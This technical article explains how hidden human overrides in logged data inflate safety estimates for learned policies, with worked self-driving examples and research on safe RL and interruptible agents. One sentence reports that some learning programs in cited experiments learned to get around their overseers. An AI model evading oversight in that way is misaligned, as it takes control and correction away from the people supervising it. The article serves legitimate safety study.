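# Hidden human oversight in logged data and the safety lost when a learned policy replaces it

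## What a log of a supervised system records

Many automated systems at first run under the supervision of a person who can step in, and some always do. For example, a safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car, and a nurse checks the dose a program recommends before giving it. The resulting safety record reflects what both the machine and the person did. If the stored data omit the person's actions, anyone who later uses the record to train a new system, or to argue that the old one can run unattended, will be relying on safety that the machine did not produce by itself.

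Suppose a test car approaches a crossing and a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van. The software would have kept the car at the same speed, but the safety driver brakes and the car stops two metres short. The trip log contains the camera images, the speed at each second and an outcome entry of "no collision". It has no field for who braked, so an engineer who opens it a month later sees a safe trip and no record that the driver intervened.

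### Policy, overseer and override

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose policy sets the steering angle and acceleration. A *log* is the stored record of situations, actions and outcomes from a system in use. It includes only what the sensors and files captured of each situation, which may leave out much that a person on the spot could see. The *baseline policy* is the one already in use, whose performance any new policy has to match or beat.

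The *overseer* is the person who watches the system and can change what it does. An *override* is an instance of her replacing or correcting its action. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, describes the usual arrangement in robotics, in which a supervisor watches the robot and takes the controls when the policy is about to act wrongly. In some systems, a learned checker, rather than a person, decides when the supervisor takes over.

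Once overrides are possible, every decision has two actions attached to it. The *proposed action* is what the policy would have done. The *executed action* is what the car or the infusion pump actually did:

executed action = the proposed action, if the overseer lets it stand; the overseer's action, if she does not.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) give the same rule for an automatic safety check that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, and note that a human could also supply the replacement.

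*Supervised performance*, which the log measures, is what the policy and overseer achieve together. *Standalone performance* is what the policy would achieve with no overseer. The two can be equal if the overseer never acts, or acts only when nothing was about to go wrong. An overseer can also do harm, for instance by braking hard in front of a lorry. But where she prevents accidents, supervised performance is better, and nobody can calculate the difference from a log that omits her overrides.

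A *hidden override* is an override that affected the outcome but that either the log does not record as an override or the learner does not use. The second case can arise when a company keeps careful notes on its safety drivers in one database but trains its software from another.

### How a program learns from a fixed log

*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding a policy that collects as much *reward* as possible. A reward is a number that scores what happened, such as 0 for an uneventful second of driving or −100 for a collision. In the textbook version, the program tries actions and observes the results. That is dangerous with cars and patients, so *offline* reinforcement learning uses an existing log that the learner cannot add to.

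Each entry records a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. The program uses many entries to estimate how much reward, including later rewards, tends to follow each action in each situation. It then builds a policy that chooses the action with the highest estimate. The program never drives while it learns, so its estimate for braking depends entirely on what followed the entries with "brake" in the action field.

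*Imitation learning* copies the logged action in each situation and does not use the rewards. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) apply the term to settings where the learner has records of an expert at work but not the full reward function. In a supervised log, it may be unclear who the expert was, because the actions might be the software's, the driver's or a mixture.

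*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a policy would perform before it is deployed, using data collected under another policy. A common method reweights the log. Suppose the old policy braked in 40 per cent of situations of a certain kind and the new one would brake in 80 per cent. Each logged case with braking then counts double, and each case without it counts a third (0.2 divided by 0.6). The weight for a whole trip is the product of these ratios over all its decisions, so a handful of unusual trips can dominate the estimate.

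### The safe policy improvement guarantee

A policy learned offline may perform well on logged data but badly once deployed. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) explain that this is hard to correct because developers often install a policy on many devices at once and cannot patch them quickly, and because in fields like crop management or clinical testing a treatment's results may take years to appear. When a baseline policy has a good record, developers can reduce the risk by keeping the new policy close to it or by rejecting any new policy that fails a comparison with it.

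*Safe policy improvement* means learning a new policy from a log with a guarantee that it is, with high probability, not much worse than the baseline. As a formula:

P[ V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

V is the *value* of a policy, its expected total reward from the start, with later rewards counting for less: V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. ζ (zeta) is the shortfall the user will accept, and δ (delta) is the probability that the promise fails. With ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, there is at most a one in twenty chance that the new policy's value is more than one point below the old policy's. This probability reflects uncertainty about the environment, because the log is limited, and is not a crash rate.

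Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, get such a guarantee by testing. The user sets a performance floor, and the algorithm may return a policy below it with probability at most δ. It uses a fifth of the logged trips to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it once. From the reweighted test trips, it computes a lower bound on the candidate's value. If the bound clears the floor, it returns the candidate; otherwise it returns no solution. In their experiments, they set δ at 0.05 and the floor at the measured performance of the initial policy, so that a user could switch from that policy with little risk of a loss. The guarantee weakens when the procedure is repeated. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the bound on the chance of returning at least one bad policy in k rounds from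 2δ to kδ, so after ten rounds at 0.05 that chance could be as high as one half.

Laroche and colleagues restrict the search instead. They count how often each pair of situation and action occurs in the log. If every pair occurs at least

N = 8V²ₘₐₓ / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(2·|X|·|A|·2^|X| / δ)

times, where Vₘₐₓ is the largest possible value, |X| the number of situations and |A| the number of actions, then the policy that looks best on the log satisfies the guarantee. Halving ζ quadruples the data needed, and few real logs come near such counts. So for each pair that falls short of a chosen threshold, their method copies the baseline's own probability of taking that action, and it looks for improvements only where the data are thick. The shortfall ζ then follows from the threshold. They describe the method as asking the baseline for help when it lacks knowledge.

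When a human driver oversees the car, the measured performance that serves as the floor is supervised performance. This does no harm by itself, since it only raises the floor. But the estimate of V(new) comes from the same trips, so if the driver's help is hidden in them, it is included in that estimate too. The guarantee can then be valid for the new policy with the driver in the car and worth very little once she gets out. Thomas and colleagues state the assumption that fails here: the mechanisms that produce rewards and next situations must stay the same. If the log leaves the driver out, she is one of those mechanisms, and removing her breaks the assumption.

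Copying the baseline can also be unsafe. Laroche and colleagues assume access to the policy that collected the data. On a supervised trip, that policy was the software and driver together, but the engineers have only the software on file. Dangerous moments are rare, so they are likely to fall below the count threshold, where the method copies the software's own behavior. That behavior was safe in the log because the driver corrected it. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where the log has the actions but not the policy behind them, and the learner has to estimate the baseline from the actions. If those are the executed actions, the estimate describes the software and driver together.

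### Hidden confounders and overlap

A log can mislead even when no one oversaw the system. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives two separate reasons for this. The old policy acted differently from how the new one would, and it may have acted on facts that the log doesn't include. Caution where data is sparse helps with the difference between policies but does not correct for the missing facts.

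A *hidden confounder* is something that influenced both the action and the outcome but is missing from the log. Suppose a parent keeps a child home from school on mornings when the child looks pale, but the family diary records only "stayed home" and "had a fever by evening". Anyone who learns from the diary will conclude that staying home causes fevers. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general case, in which the agent who acted in the past could see the recorded context and something else, while the learner has only the context, the action and the outcome, and must produce a policy that works from the context alone.

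Collecting more entries of the same kind does not remove this confounding. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The analyst sets a limit on how strongly the missing factor could have acted and gets back a range of possible values for the policy. Setting the limit is a matter of judgement, because nobody measured the factor. If the range is narrow, the estimate remains usable under some confounding, but if it is wide, the analyst should not rely on the estimate without better data.

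Overseers are a natural source of hidden confounders, because their job is to notice what the system misses. If a safety driver braked because a cyclist was looking at her phone, and the cameras did not pick that up, then the cyclist's distraction affected both the braking and the danger, but the log does not record it.

*Overlap* means that the log contains each action in every situation where the new policy might take it. Someone who has carried an umbrella on every wet day cannot learn from her diary how wet she would get without one. In *Learning from the Unseen*, Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026) require only that the old data contain whatever the new policy would do. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which every action has at least a fixed minimum probability in every situation, and warns that when this minimum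 is tiny, the weights become large and the estimates unstable.

A good overseer eliminates overlap in the situations where it would be most informative. If the driver brakes every time a cyclist rides out, the log contains no case of the car holding its speed in that situation, and so no evidence of what would happen if it did.

### Three kinds of log

How much of this an analyst can see depends on what the log's action field contains. For the braking scene, the field could contain any of three entries.

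| Kind of log | What it holds | Entry for the braking scene |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal log | Proposed action only | Hold speed; no collision |
| Unmarked log | Executed action, with no mark for overrides | Brake; no collision |
| Marked log | Both actions, with the override marked | Software: hold speed. Driver: brake (override); no collision |

A proposal log can be used to estimate how well a policy does with this overseer behind it, provided that she keeps reacting to the same proposals in the same way, but not how the policy would do alone. Krasowski and colleagues call learning from such entries "naive". The program pairs the action it suggested with the reward for the action that replaced it. The lack of overlap is also hard to see in the log, which may contain many entries for "hold speed" near a cyclist, all with good endings, although the car never held its speed.

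Bian and colleagues study a similar problem in hospital records, where the recorded medication can differ from the one the patient received. They show that treating the two as the same generally biases off-policy evaluation. Their remedy uses the next situation as evidence of the true action, just as a sudden drop in speed is evidence of braking. One of its requirements is that the recorded action carry some information about the true one in every situation. Software that always proposes "hold speed", whatever the driver then does, would not meet this requirement.

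Researchers can use an unmarked log to estimate what tends to happen after the car brakes in front of a cyclist, because it records the action the car took. The log is therefore a reasonable basis for judging a new policy that would do its own braking, as long as it includes the actions that policy would take in similar situations and the driver was not reacting to something the sensors missed. They cannot use it to determine what the old software would have done alone, because it does not distinguish the driver's braking from the software's.

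A log that marks interventions also shows where and how often the policy needed correcting. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, recommends recording the autonomous, assisted and resumed stretches of each run separately, along with what triggered the takeover. It also counts any run with an intervention as assisted, even if the robot finishes the job by itself. Driving data often record *disengagements*, in which automated driving mode ends during a trip, often because the operator takes over. A disengagement is only a partial mark, because it shows that control changed hands but may not show what the software was about to do. A falling number of interventions is not necessarily good news, because, as *Physical AI* points out, failures may be rising at the same time.

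Even a complete marked log records only that the software proposed to hold speed and that the driver braked, not what would have happened in the next few seconds if she had done nothing. Bareinboim and colleagues use almost this case, whether the hard brake prevented the accident, as their example of a counterfactual question, which they distinguish from questions about what one sees and about what an action would do. Anyone using a marked log to determine how the software would perform alone has to supply those missing seconds, for example by simulation or a trial on a closed track.

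## A worked example of how an override misleads a learner

In this invented example, a company runs a self-driving car for 10,000 trips with a safety driver at the wheel. On 200 of those trips the car meets a hazard, a cyclist riding out from behind a van, and the software chooses either "fast" (hold speed) or "slow" (brake early). At a hazard, "fast" always causes harm unless the driver overrides it, while "slow" never does. On the other 9,800 trips, neither action causes harm.

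The baseline software proposes "fast" at half of the hazards. The driver catches 95 of those 100 proposals and brakes, but she misses 5.

| Software proposes | Driver | Car executes | Trips | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Overrides | Slow | 95 | 0 |
| Fast | Misses it | Fast | 5 | 5 |
| Slow | Lets it stand | Slow | 100 | 0 |

Supervised performance is therefore 5 harms per 10,000 trips. Standalone, the same software would cause 100.

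The company wants shorter trips, and a fast approach saves some time even if the driver brakes at the end. The company will accept a new policy that causes at most 10 harms per 10,000 trips. A separate limit on harm fits the theory, because *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) extends the method of Laroche and colleagues to several objectives, so harm can have its own guarantee alongside speed.

None of the errors below comes from having too few trips. The example treats the logged frequencies as exact, except where a method itself counts entries. Real guarantees require far more data than this example has. With a harm scored as −1, a shortfall ζ of 5 harms per 10,000 trips and δ at 0.05, the count condition of Laroche and colleagues requires about 200 million entries for each situation-action pair, even with only two situations and two actions.

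### Proposed actions in the log

Suppose first that the log records what the software proposed and how the trip ended. At hazards, it has 100 entries for "fast", 5 of them with harm, and 100 for "slow", none with harm. "Fast" therefore seems to cause harm 5 per cent of the time, and an analyst would predict 10 harms over the 200 hazards from a new policy that always proposes "fast". Reweighting the log also gives 10, because the new policy proposes "fast" twice as often as the baseline did and each of the 5 harms counts double. On this estimate the new policy meets the limit, but without the driver it would cause 200 harms.

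As a forecast for the new policy with the same driver, 10 is correct. She would face 200 "fast" proposals, catch 190 and miss 10. To see why this holds in general, write o(b | s, a) for the probability that the car executes action b when the software proposes a in situation s, and p(next | s, b) for the probability of the next situation once the car has executed b. What follows a proposal is then

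q(next | s, a) = Σ_b o(b | s, a) · p(next | s, b)

and the same averaging gives the reward. These two averages define a complete environment with the driver inside it, and a log of proposals is an ordinary log from that environment. Any theorem about learning from logs applies to it. Laroche and colleagues compare the new policy and the baseline in the one true environment that produced the data, so their guarantee becomes

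P[ V_o(new) ≥ V_o(baseline) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

where V_o is the value of a policy with this driver behind it. Counting each harm as −1 per 10,000 trips, V_o is −5 for the baseline and −10 for the new policy, and with ζ = 5 the inequality just holds. Standalone, the values are −100 and −200. The shortfall is 100, twenty times what the company agreed to.

No method can recover the standalone figure from this log alone. Imagine a second world in which "fast" at a hazard causes harm only 5 per cent of the time and the driver never touches the controls. It produces the same log, with 5 harms in 100 "fast" entries and none in 100 "slow" entries. In that world, an unattended car that always goes fast causes 10 harms. Any method that has only the log must treat the two worlds alike. If it approves the new policy for unattended use in the second world, where that is right, it also approves it in the first,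 where the policy causes 200 harms. If it rejects the policy in both, it can never approve a faster policy from such a log, however safe that policy is. So a guarantee computed from proposals can cover only the new policy with the driver in place.

It also requires that o stay the same. Under the new policy, the driver has to catch twice as many mistakes, and if her success rate slips from 95 to 90 per cent, harm rises to 20, which is over the policy's limit. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) let the executed action depend on the whole policy as well as on the situation, so their formal model can represent a driver who relaxes or tires as the software changes.

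An explicit safety check doesn't solve the problem if it is built from the same log. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that safe policy improvement guarantees only approximate improvement over a baseline assumed to be safe, and sets no lower bound on actual safety. They add a shield, a filter that removes any action too likely to lead to a state the user has marked as unsafe. The shield puts an interval around each estimated probability, which is wide when the log has few entries, and uses the worst value in the interval. On their four benchmarks, it prevented unsafe policies in most cases.

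Suppose a filter applied to the invented log tolerates a 10 per cent risk and accepts a 5 per cent chance that its interval misses the true value. With 100 "fast" entries, the interval is about 14 points either way, so the worst case is 19 per cent and the filter blocks "fast". With a million entries at the same rate, the worst case falls to 5.1 per cent and the filter allows it. More data has made the filter less safe because the interval narrows around a risk measured with the driver's help.

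### Executed actions, with the hazard visible

Now suppose the log records what the car did and the cameras pick up the cyclist. At hazards, the log has 5 entries for "fast", all with harm, and 195 for "slow", none with harm. It therefore shows the true harm rate for "fast", 100 per cent. A policy that imitates the log goes fast at 2.5 per cent of hazards and causes 5 harms per 10,000 trips without a driver. A learner that is free to improve on the log can stop going fast at hazards and cause none. The learned policy now includes the driver's 95 corrections and can make them without her.

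This works because the recorded outcomes resulted from the recorded actions. A method that needs the baseline as a fallback can still fail, because the saved software is not the policy that produced the log.

Under the copying rule of Laroche and colleagues with a threshold of 50 entries, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of choosing "fast" at a hazard, because the log contains fewer than 50 such entries. If the engineers supply the software as the baseline, that probability is one half and the new policy, running by itself, causes 100 harms, even though every relevant log entry is evidence that "fast" is dangerous. If they estimate the baseline from the executed actions, as in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, the probability is 2.5 per cent and the policy causes 5 harms. Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser rule, under which the new policy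 may take a rare action less often than the baseline but never more often. That rule would let the learner drop "fast" and cause no harm. It has no proven guarantee, but in their experiments it was even safer than the copying rule, which has one.

The example favors imitation because each trip contains only one decision, whereas mistakes compound over many decisions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from the result that a learner with error rate ε in the expert's own situations can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, since one mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 20 decisions per trip, that is up to 0.4 mistakes per trip, compared with 0.02 if mistakes did not compound.

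Ross and colleagues' game experiments show the same problem. In a racing game, a steering program trained on a human expert's laps did not improve when given more laps, because they were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from errors. In Super Mario Bros., the trained controller often got stuck against obstacles that the expert had always jumped well in advance. A good safety driver also acts early, so her log may contain few examples of late recoveries. Ross and colleagues fix this by letting the learner act and recording what the expert would have done in the situations it reaches. After 15 rounds, their racing program no longer fell off the track.

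### Executed actions, with the hazard visible only to the driver

Suppose instead that the cameras miss the cyclist and only the driver sees her. The software can't distinguish the 200 hazards from 1,800 harmless situations among the other trips, in which it also proposes "fast" half the time. The driver can, and doesn't override the software in the harmless ones.

| In the 2,000 look-alike situations | Car executes "fast" | Car executes "slow" |
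|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 900 | 900 |
| Hazard | 5 | 195 |
| What the learner sees | 905, with 5 harms | 1,095, with no harm |

"Fast" now has a harm rate of 5 in 905, or 0.55 per cent. An analyst would predict about 11 harms from always going fast, just over the limit. Going fast 90 per cent of the time lowers the prediction to 9.9, so the company would approve that policy. Without the driver's overrides, it would cause 180 harms. Always going fast causes harm in 200 of the 2,000 situations, or 10 per cent, about eighteen times the logged rate. The logged rate is low because the driver let "fast" stand mostly where she could see that it was safe.

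Imitation does hardly better than the unsupervised software. The learner cannot tell hazards from harmless situations, so it chooses "fast" in both at the overall rate in the data, 905 in 2,000 or about 45 per cent. This causes about 90 harms across the 200 hazards. The data include all 95 of the driver's corrections, but the learner spreads their effect over all 2,000 situations, only a tenth of which are dangerous, so they prevent about 10 harms instead of 95.

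*Always going slow* would be safe, and the log gives a correct estimate of its harm, but the car would also brake in all 1,800 harmless situations. A company that gives enough weight to harm can therefore still get a safe, though slow, policy from this log. The danger is that the log understates the harm of going fast.

According to *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026), people who train control software on old data usually assume that the system that collected the data had the same sensors as the one they will deploy. That assumption is often false when a human oversaw the original system.

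The same error can lead a company to replace a person who is outperforming its algorithm. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) gives a numerical example in which a fact missing from the log is true half the time. When it is true, acting gives a loss of −2 and not acting gives 0; when it is false, acting gives 0 and not acting gives −1, and lower losses are better. A human who can partly sense the fact acts 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent when it is false, for an average loss of −1.2. The logged cases in which she acted average −1.6, because she acted mostly when acting was the better choice, so an algorithm that always acts appears to outperform her. It would actually average −1, which is worse than her average.

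As with any hidden confounder, more trips will not reveal the mistake. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, prove that the same data can be consistent with very different values for a new policy. They construct two environments, each with its own logging policy that can use a hidden factor, that produce exactly the same distribution of data. The value of a new policy that cannot use the factor differs between them by 2εH, where H is the number of steps and ε measures how strongly the hidden factor influenced the old decisions. With rewards between 0 and 1, H = 10 and ε = 0.49, the difference is 9.8 out of a possible 10.

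The company could supply the missing information with a better camera, or with a box for the driver to tick when she sees a cyclist. It could also keep her in the car. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated policies that use a human's intended action when choosing their own, and the policies that used it most came close to the best attainable result. They conclude that a machine should keep using a human's intuition for as long as the human has access to information about the task, even after the machine has finished learning.

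### What the override rate can establish

A log that marks overrides supports a claim about unattended use that needs no learning at all. Suppose the company keeps the baseline software exactly as it is and only takes the driver out. Imagine each trip happening twice, with the same traffic and the same chance events, once with her and once without. Until she first overrides something, the two trips are identical, because she hasn't yet changed anything. So if the unsupervised trip ends in harm, one of two things is true of the supervised one: either the same harm happened there too, before any override, or she had already stepped in. Therefore

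standalone harm ≤ logged harm before any override + share of trips with an override

In the example, the upper bound is 5 harms + 95 overrides = 100 per 10,000 trips. This equals the number of harms the software would cause alone, because each override prevented one. The bound is usually looser. If the driver had also braked needlessly on 300 harmless trips, the bound would be 400, while the true figure would still be 100. The marked log also gives a minimum of 5, because the 5 harms that came before any override would have happened even without her.

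Ross and colleagues use an older form of the argument, for an expert who takes over at random with probability β at each step. The learner acts alone for all T steps with probability (1 − β)^T, and such a run is no different from one without an expert. The chance of any takeover is at most Tβ, so the bound is informative only if Tβ is below 1, meaning that fewer than one takeover is expected per run. If a driver overrides each decision independently with a probability of 1 per cent, then 63 per cent of trips with 100 decisions contain an override, but the bound for those trips is 100 per cent, which is uninformative.

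Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) derive a similar limit in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* without assuming that takeovers are random. They bound the difference between the situations a learner encounters under supervision and those it would encounter alone, using the intervention rate weighted by how much teacher and learner disagree. With γ at 0.99 and total disagreement in one per cent of steps, the bound is 1.98, where the largest possible difference is 2. They therefore recommend keeping the intervention rate low during training, which reduces how much performance drops once the teacher leaves.

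The simple bound fails once the policy changes. For the policy that always goes fast, the bound computed from the log is still 5 + 95 = 100 harms, but the policy causes 200 when no driver can override it. Its trips differ from the logged ones whenever it proposes an action the baseline didn't, even if the driver never overrode the baseline. At 100 of the hazards, the baseline proposed "slow", so the driver had nothing to correct and the log contains no override to count.

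The company can correct this by scoring every override as a harm before it evaluates the new policy. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) train policies this way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. An automatic rule takes over when a proposed action looks too risky compared with a backup policy, and the learner treats the takeover as the end of the run, with a penalty of −1. They prove that if the learned policy comes within ε of the best possible score under these penalties, its probability of reaching an unsafe state without the rule is at most ε higher than with it. However, this method can make the learned policy too cautious, and it may lose more performance the more often the rule would interrupt the best policy.

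On the invented log, the same scoring raises the failure count for "fast" at a hazard from 5 in 100 proposals to 100 in 100. The predicted harm from always going fast becomes 200, which is correct. The prediction is also correct when only the driver can see the hazard. In the 2,000 look-alike situations, the software proposed "fast" 1,000 times, with 5 harms and 95 overrides. That is a failure rate of 10 per cent, which again predicts 200 harms. The driver's hidden knowledge doesn't distort this estimate because it influenced the executed actions, while the proposals came from software whose inputs the company can record in full. If some overrides were needless, the figure overestimates the harm, which is safer than underestimating it.

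### Conditions for carrying the record over

If a company keeps its overseer, it can rely on a log of proposals as long as she responds as she did before, even at a new workload that the log doesn't cover. The new policy also can make only proposals that the baseline sometimes made, because her response to any others is unknown.

To move her corrections into the software, the company needs the executed actions, the outcomes that follow from them, and a situation field that contains whatever she noticed and acted on. The deployed policy must have that information too. Nobody can confirm from the log alone that the field contains what she noticed, so someone has to ask the driver why she braked. The software must also be able to do what she did. Wagener and colleagues require something similar for backup policies that use actions the learner doesn't have, such as an external kill switch. Wherever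 the overseer would step in, the learner must have at least one action of its own that the overseer would allow. If the driver got out of trouble by reversing, and the software cannot reverse, her record gives little information about what the software can achieve.

The company can rely on the override-rate bound if it wants to run unchanged software unattended, provided that the log marks every intervention and the unattended car will make the same kind of trips. Switching the software off before a foggy stretch counts as an intervention, even if nobody logs it as an override. In the example, the company fails this test because the bound is 100 harms per 10,000 trips and its limit is 10. With 5 logged harms, the bound would meet the limit only if overrides occurred on no more than 5 trips. If the company improved the software and started a fresh log, it would need about 3,000 independent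 trips in a row with neither a harm nor an override to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the standalone rate is below the limit.

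## Reinforcement learners trained while an overseer changes their actions

The company in the worked example learned from a finished log. Researchers have also let programs learn by acting while a person watches and replaces their dangerous actions. Such a program produces its own log as it trains, including the overrides, and the researchers can count how often it still proposes dangerous actions.

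### Blocking harmful actions in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran an early experiment of this kind on three Atari games. In each game they chose one outcome to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. A player can avoid all three at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the games.

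A human overseer watched every frame of each slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the program proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer sent a safe one to the game instead, and the program received a penalty in place of the usual reward. The system stored each proposal with a label for whether the human had blocked it, which makes this a marked log. Saunders and colleagues then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions. The Blocker replaced the human for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

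Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight from the human and then the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of that Blocker had let through 0.002 deaths per frame. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled frames among the 20,000 in its training data, and retraining lowered the rate to 0.0001.

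The zero catastrophes in Pong were measured with the blocking switched on. Saunders and colleagues also counted how often the program still proposed a catastrophic action in the long run, and found about 0.012 proposals per episode, or one in every 83 games. They note that this is how often the program would have caused catastrophes with the blocking switched off. They attribute the proposals to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it trains on new experience. After the program had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. A comparison program, which the human blocked at first and which later received only penalties, never stopped causing catastrophes.

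Catastrophic proposals became rarer when the researchers switched off learning. A frozen copy of the program made 0.003 per episode, and a frozen copy that always took its top-rated action made none. By the override-rate bound, the first copy would cause a catastrophe in at most 0.3 per cent of unsupervised episodes. The Pong record under oversight is therefore a fairly good guide to how a program will behave unsupervised if it has stopped learning, but a poor one if it is still learning.

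The human labor was modest only because the untrained program misbehaved so often. Saunders and colleagues calculate it as

time = time per observation × observations per catastrophic proposal × catastrophic proposals needed

For Pong, the watching time was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it made a catastrophic proposal only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year of watching. A company that puts an overseer beside an already good policy will likewise wait a long time for enough overrides to learn from.

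### A model with proposed and executed actions

Frequent blocking, as Saunders and colleagues remark, in effect changes the rules of the game for the learner. Langlois and Everitt worked out what this does to different learning algorithms. They start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each situation, a discount γ, and the probability of each next situation given the present one and the action. To this they add

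P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is executed in situation s when the learner's policy is π

Langlois and Everitt extend the Markov decision process with a term for the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the extended model a *modified-action Markov decision process*. With no overseer, the term equals π(a | s), the policy's own probability of choosing a. If the overseer is a driver who brakes for every cyclist, the probability of braking in front of a cyclist is 1 whatever the policy proposes. The term can also represent a worn motor or the errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit a small chip.

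In the standard model, the common learning objectives all lead to the same best policy. They come apart once P_A differs from the policy.

*Q-learning* keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 1/N(s, a) · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next situation, and N(s, a) the number of times a has occurred in s. The maximum is over all actions a′ that exist in s′. Langlois and Everitt use the executed action as a. They prove that the estimates then converge, with probability 1, to the correct values for a world with no overseer if every action occurs infinitely often in every situation. Always taking the action with the highest estimate is then the best policy for unsupervised use.

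The equation that the final estimates satisfy does not depend on the overseer, so P_A does not appear in it. There are two reasons for this. First, if the situation field is complete, what happens after the car brakes is the same whoever pressed the pedal. Second, the maximum in the formula refers to the best next action, even if the overseer would have prevented it.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had proved an earlier version of this result in 2016. They studied interruptions, in which a fixed alternative policy temporarily replaces the learner's own, and showed that Q-learning eventually learns the policy it would have learned without them. Langlois and Everitt extend the result to overseers whose response can depend on the learner's policy in any way.

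Methods that maximize the observed reward directly behave differently. An *evolution strategy*, for example, runs many variants of a policy and moves towards those with the highest total reward. It uses no information about individual steps, so it finds the policy that gets the most reward with the overseer in place. If a driver brakes for every cyclist, that policy may leave the braking to her. Some programs in both papers also learned to get around their overseers.

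*Sarsa* lies between these algorithms. It updates its estimates using the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum over all next actions. Langlois and Everitt describe two versions. *Virtual Sarsa* uses the next action that the policy would choose. It converges to the same values as Q-learning under the same condition on visits, provided its policy gradually settles on the actions with the highest estimated values. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action actually executed, so its estimates include the effects of later overrides but not of an override at the current step. In some environments, it has no stable policy to converge to.

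### Drinking the whisky

Langlois and Everitt illustrate the difference with a small grid world, adapted from one by Jan Leike and colleagues. The program has to walk to a goal, with a bottle of whisky on the way. Walking over the bottle earns a small reward, but from then on random actions often replace the ones the program chooses, making the goal harder to reach. To speed up learning, Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid and made the random steps tend away from the goal. They trained each algorithm 15 times, for 100 million steps.

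| Algorithm | What it learns from | Heads for the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Executed action, best next action | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Executed action, policy's next action | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Executed action, executed next action | No |
| Evolution strategy | Total reward | No |

Q-learning takes the whisky because it values the rest of the walk as if the program would stay sober. This is a mistake because the random steps continue for as long as the program is drunk. The same calculation is right for a car whose driver will leave after training, because the overrides will then stop. A learner should therefore take account of changes to its actions only if those changes will continue once it is in use.

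Langlois and Everitt add that if Q-learning records the action it chose, before any change, the random replacement becomes part of how the world responds to that choice. Choosing "step forward" after the whisky now has poor results in the record, so Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. This difference comes only from which action is recorded, since the algorithm and the world are the same as before.

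The proposal log in the worked example likewise made the driver part of the environment. Q-learning on that log would optimize the policy for driving with her, while Q-learning on executed actions optimizes it for driving alone. As Langlois and Everitt also state, the change to an action can be treated as part of the environment only if it depends solely on the present situation and the action the policy chooses in it. A driver who becomes less vigilant as the software improves doesn't meet this condition.

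### The visits that a good overseer prevents

Executed actions are the better record for unsupervised use, but the convergence result also requires the car to carry out every action in every situation, again and again. Learners usually meet this requirement with *epsilon-greedy*, which picks a random action now and then. Langlois and Everitt warn that epsilon-greedy doesn't guarantee the car will carry out each action often enough here, because the overseer can replace the random action too.

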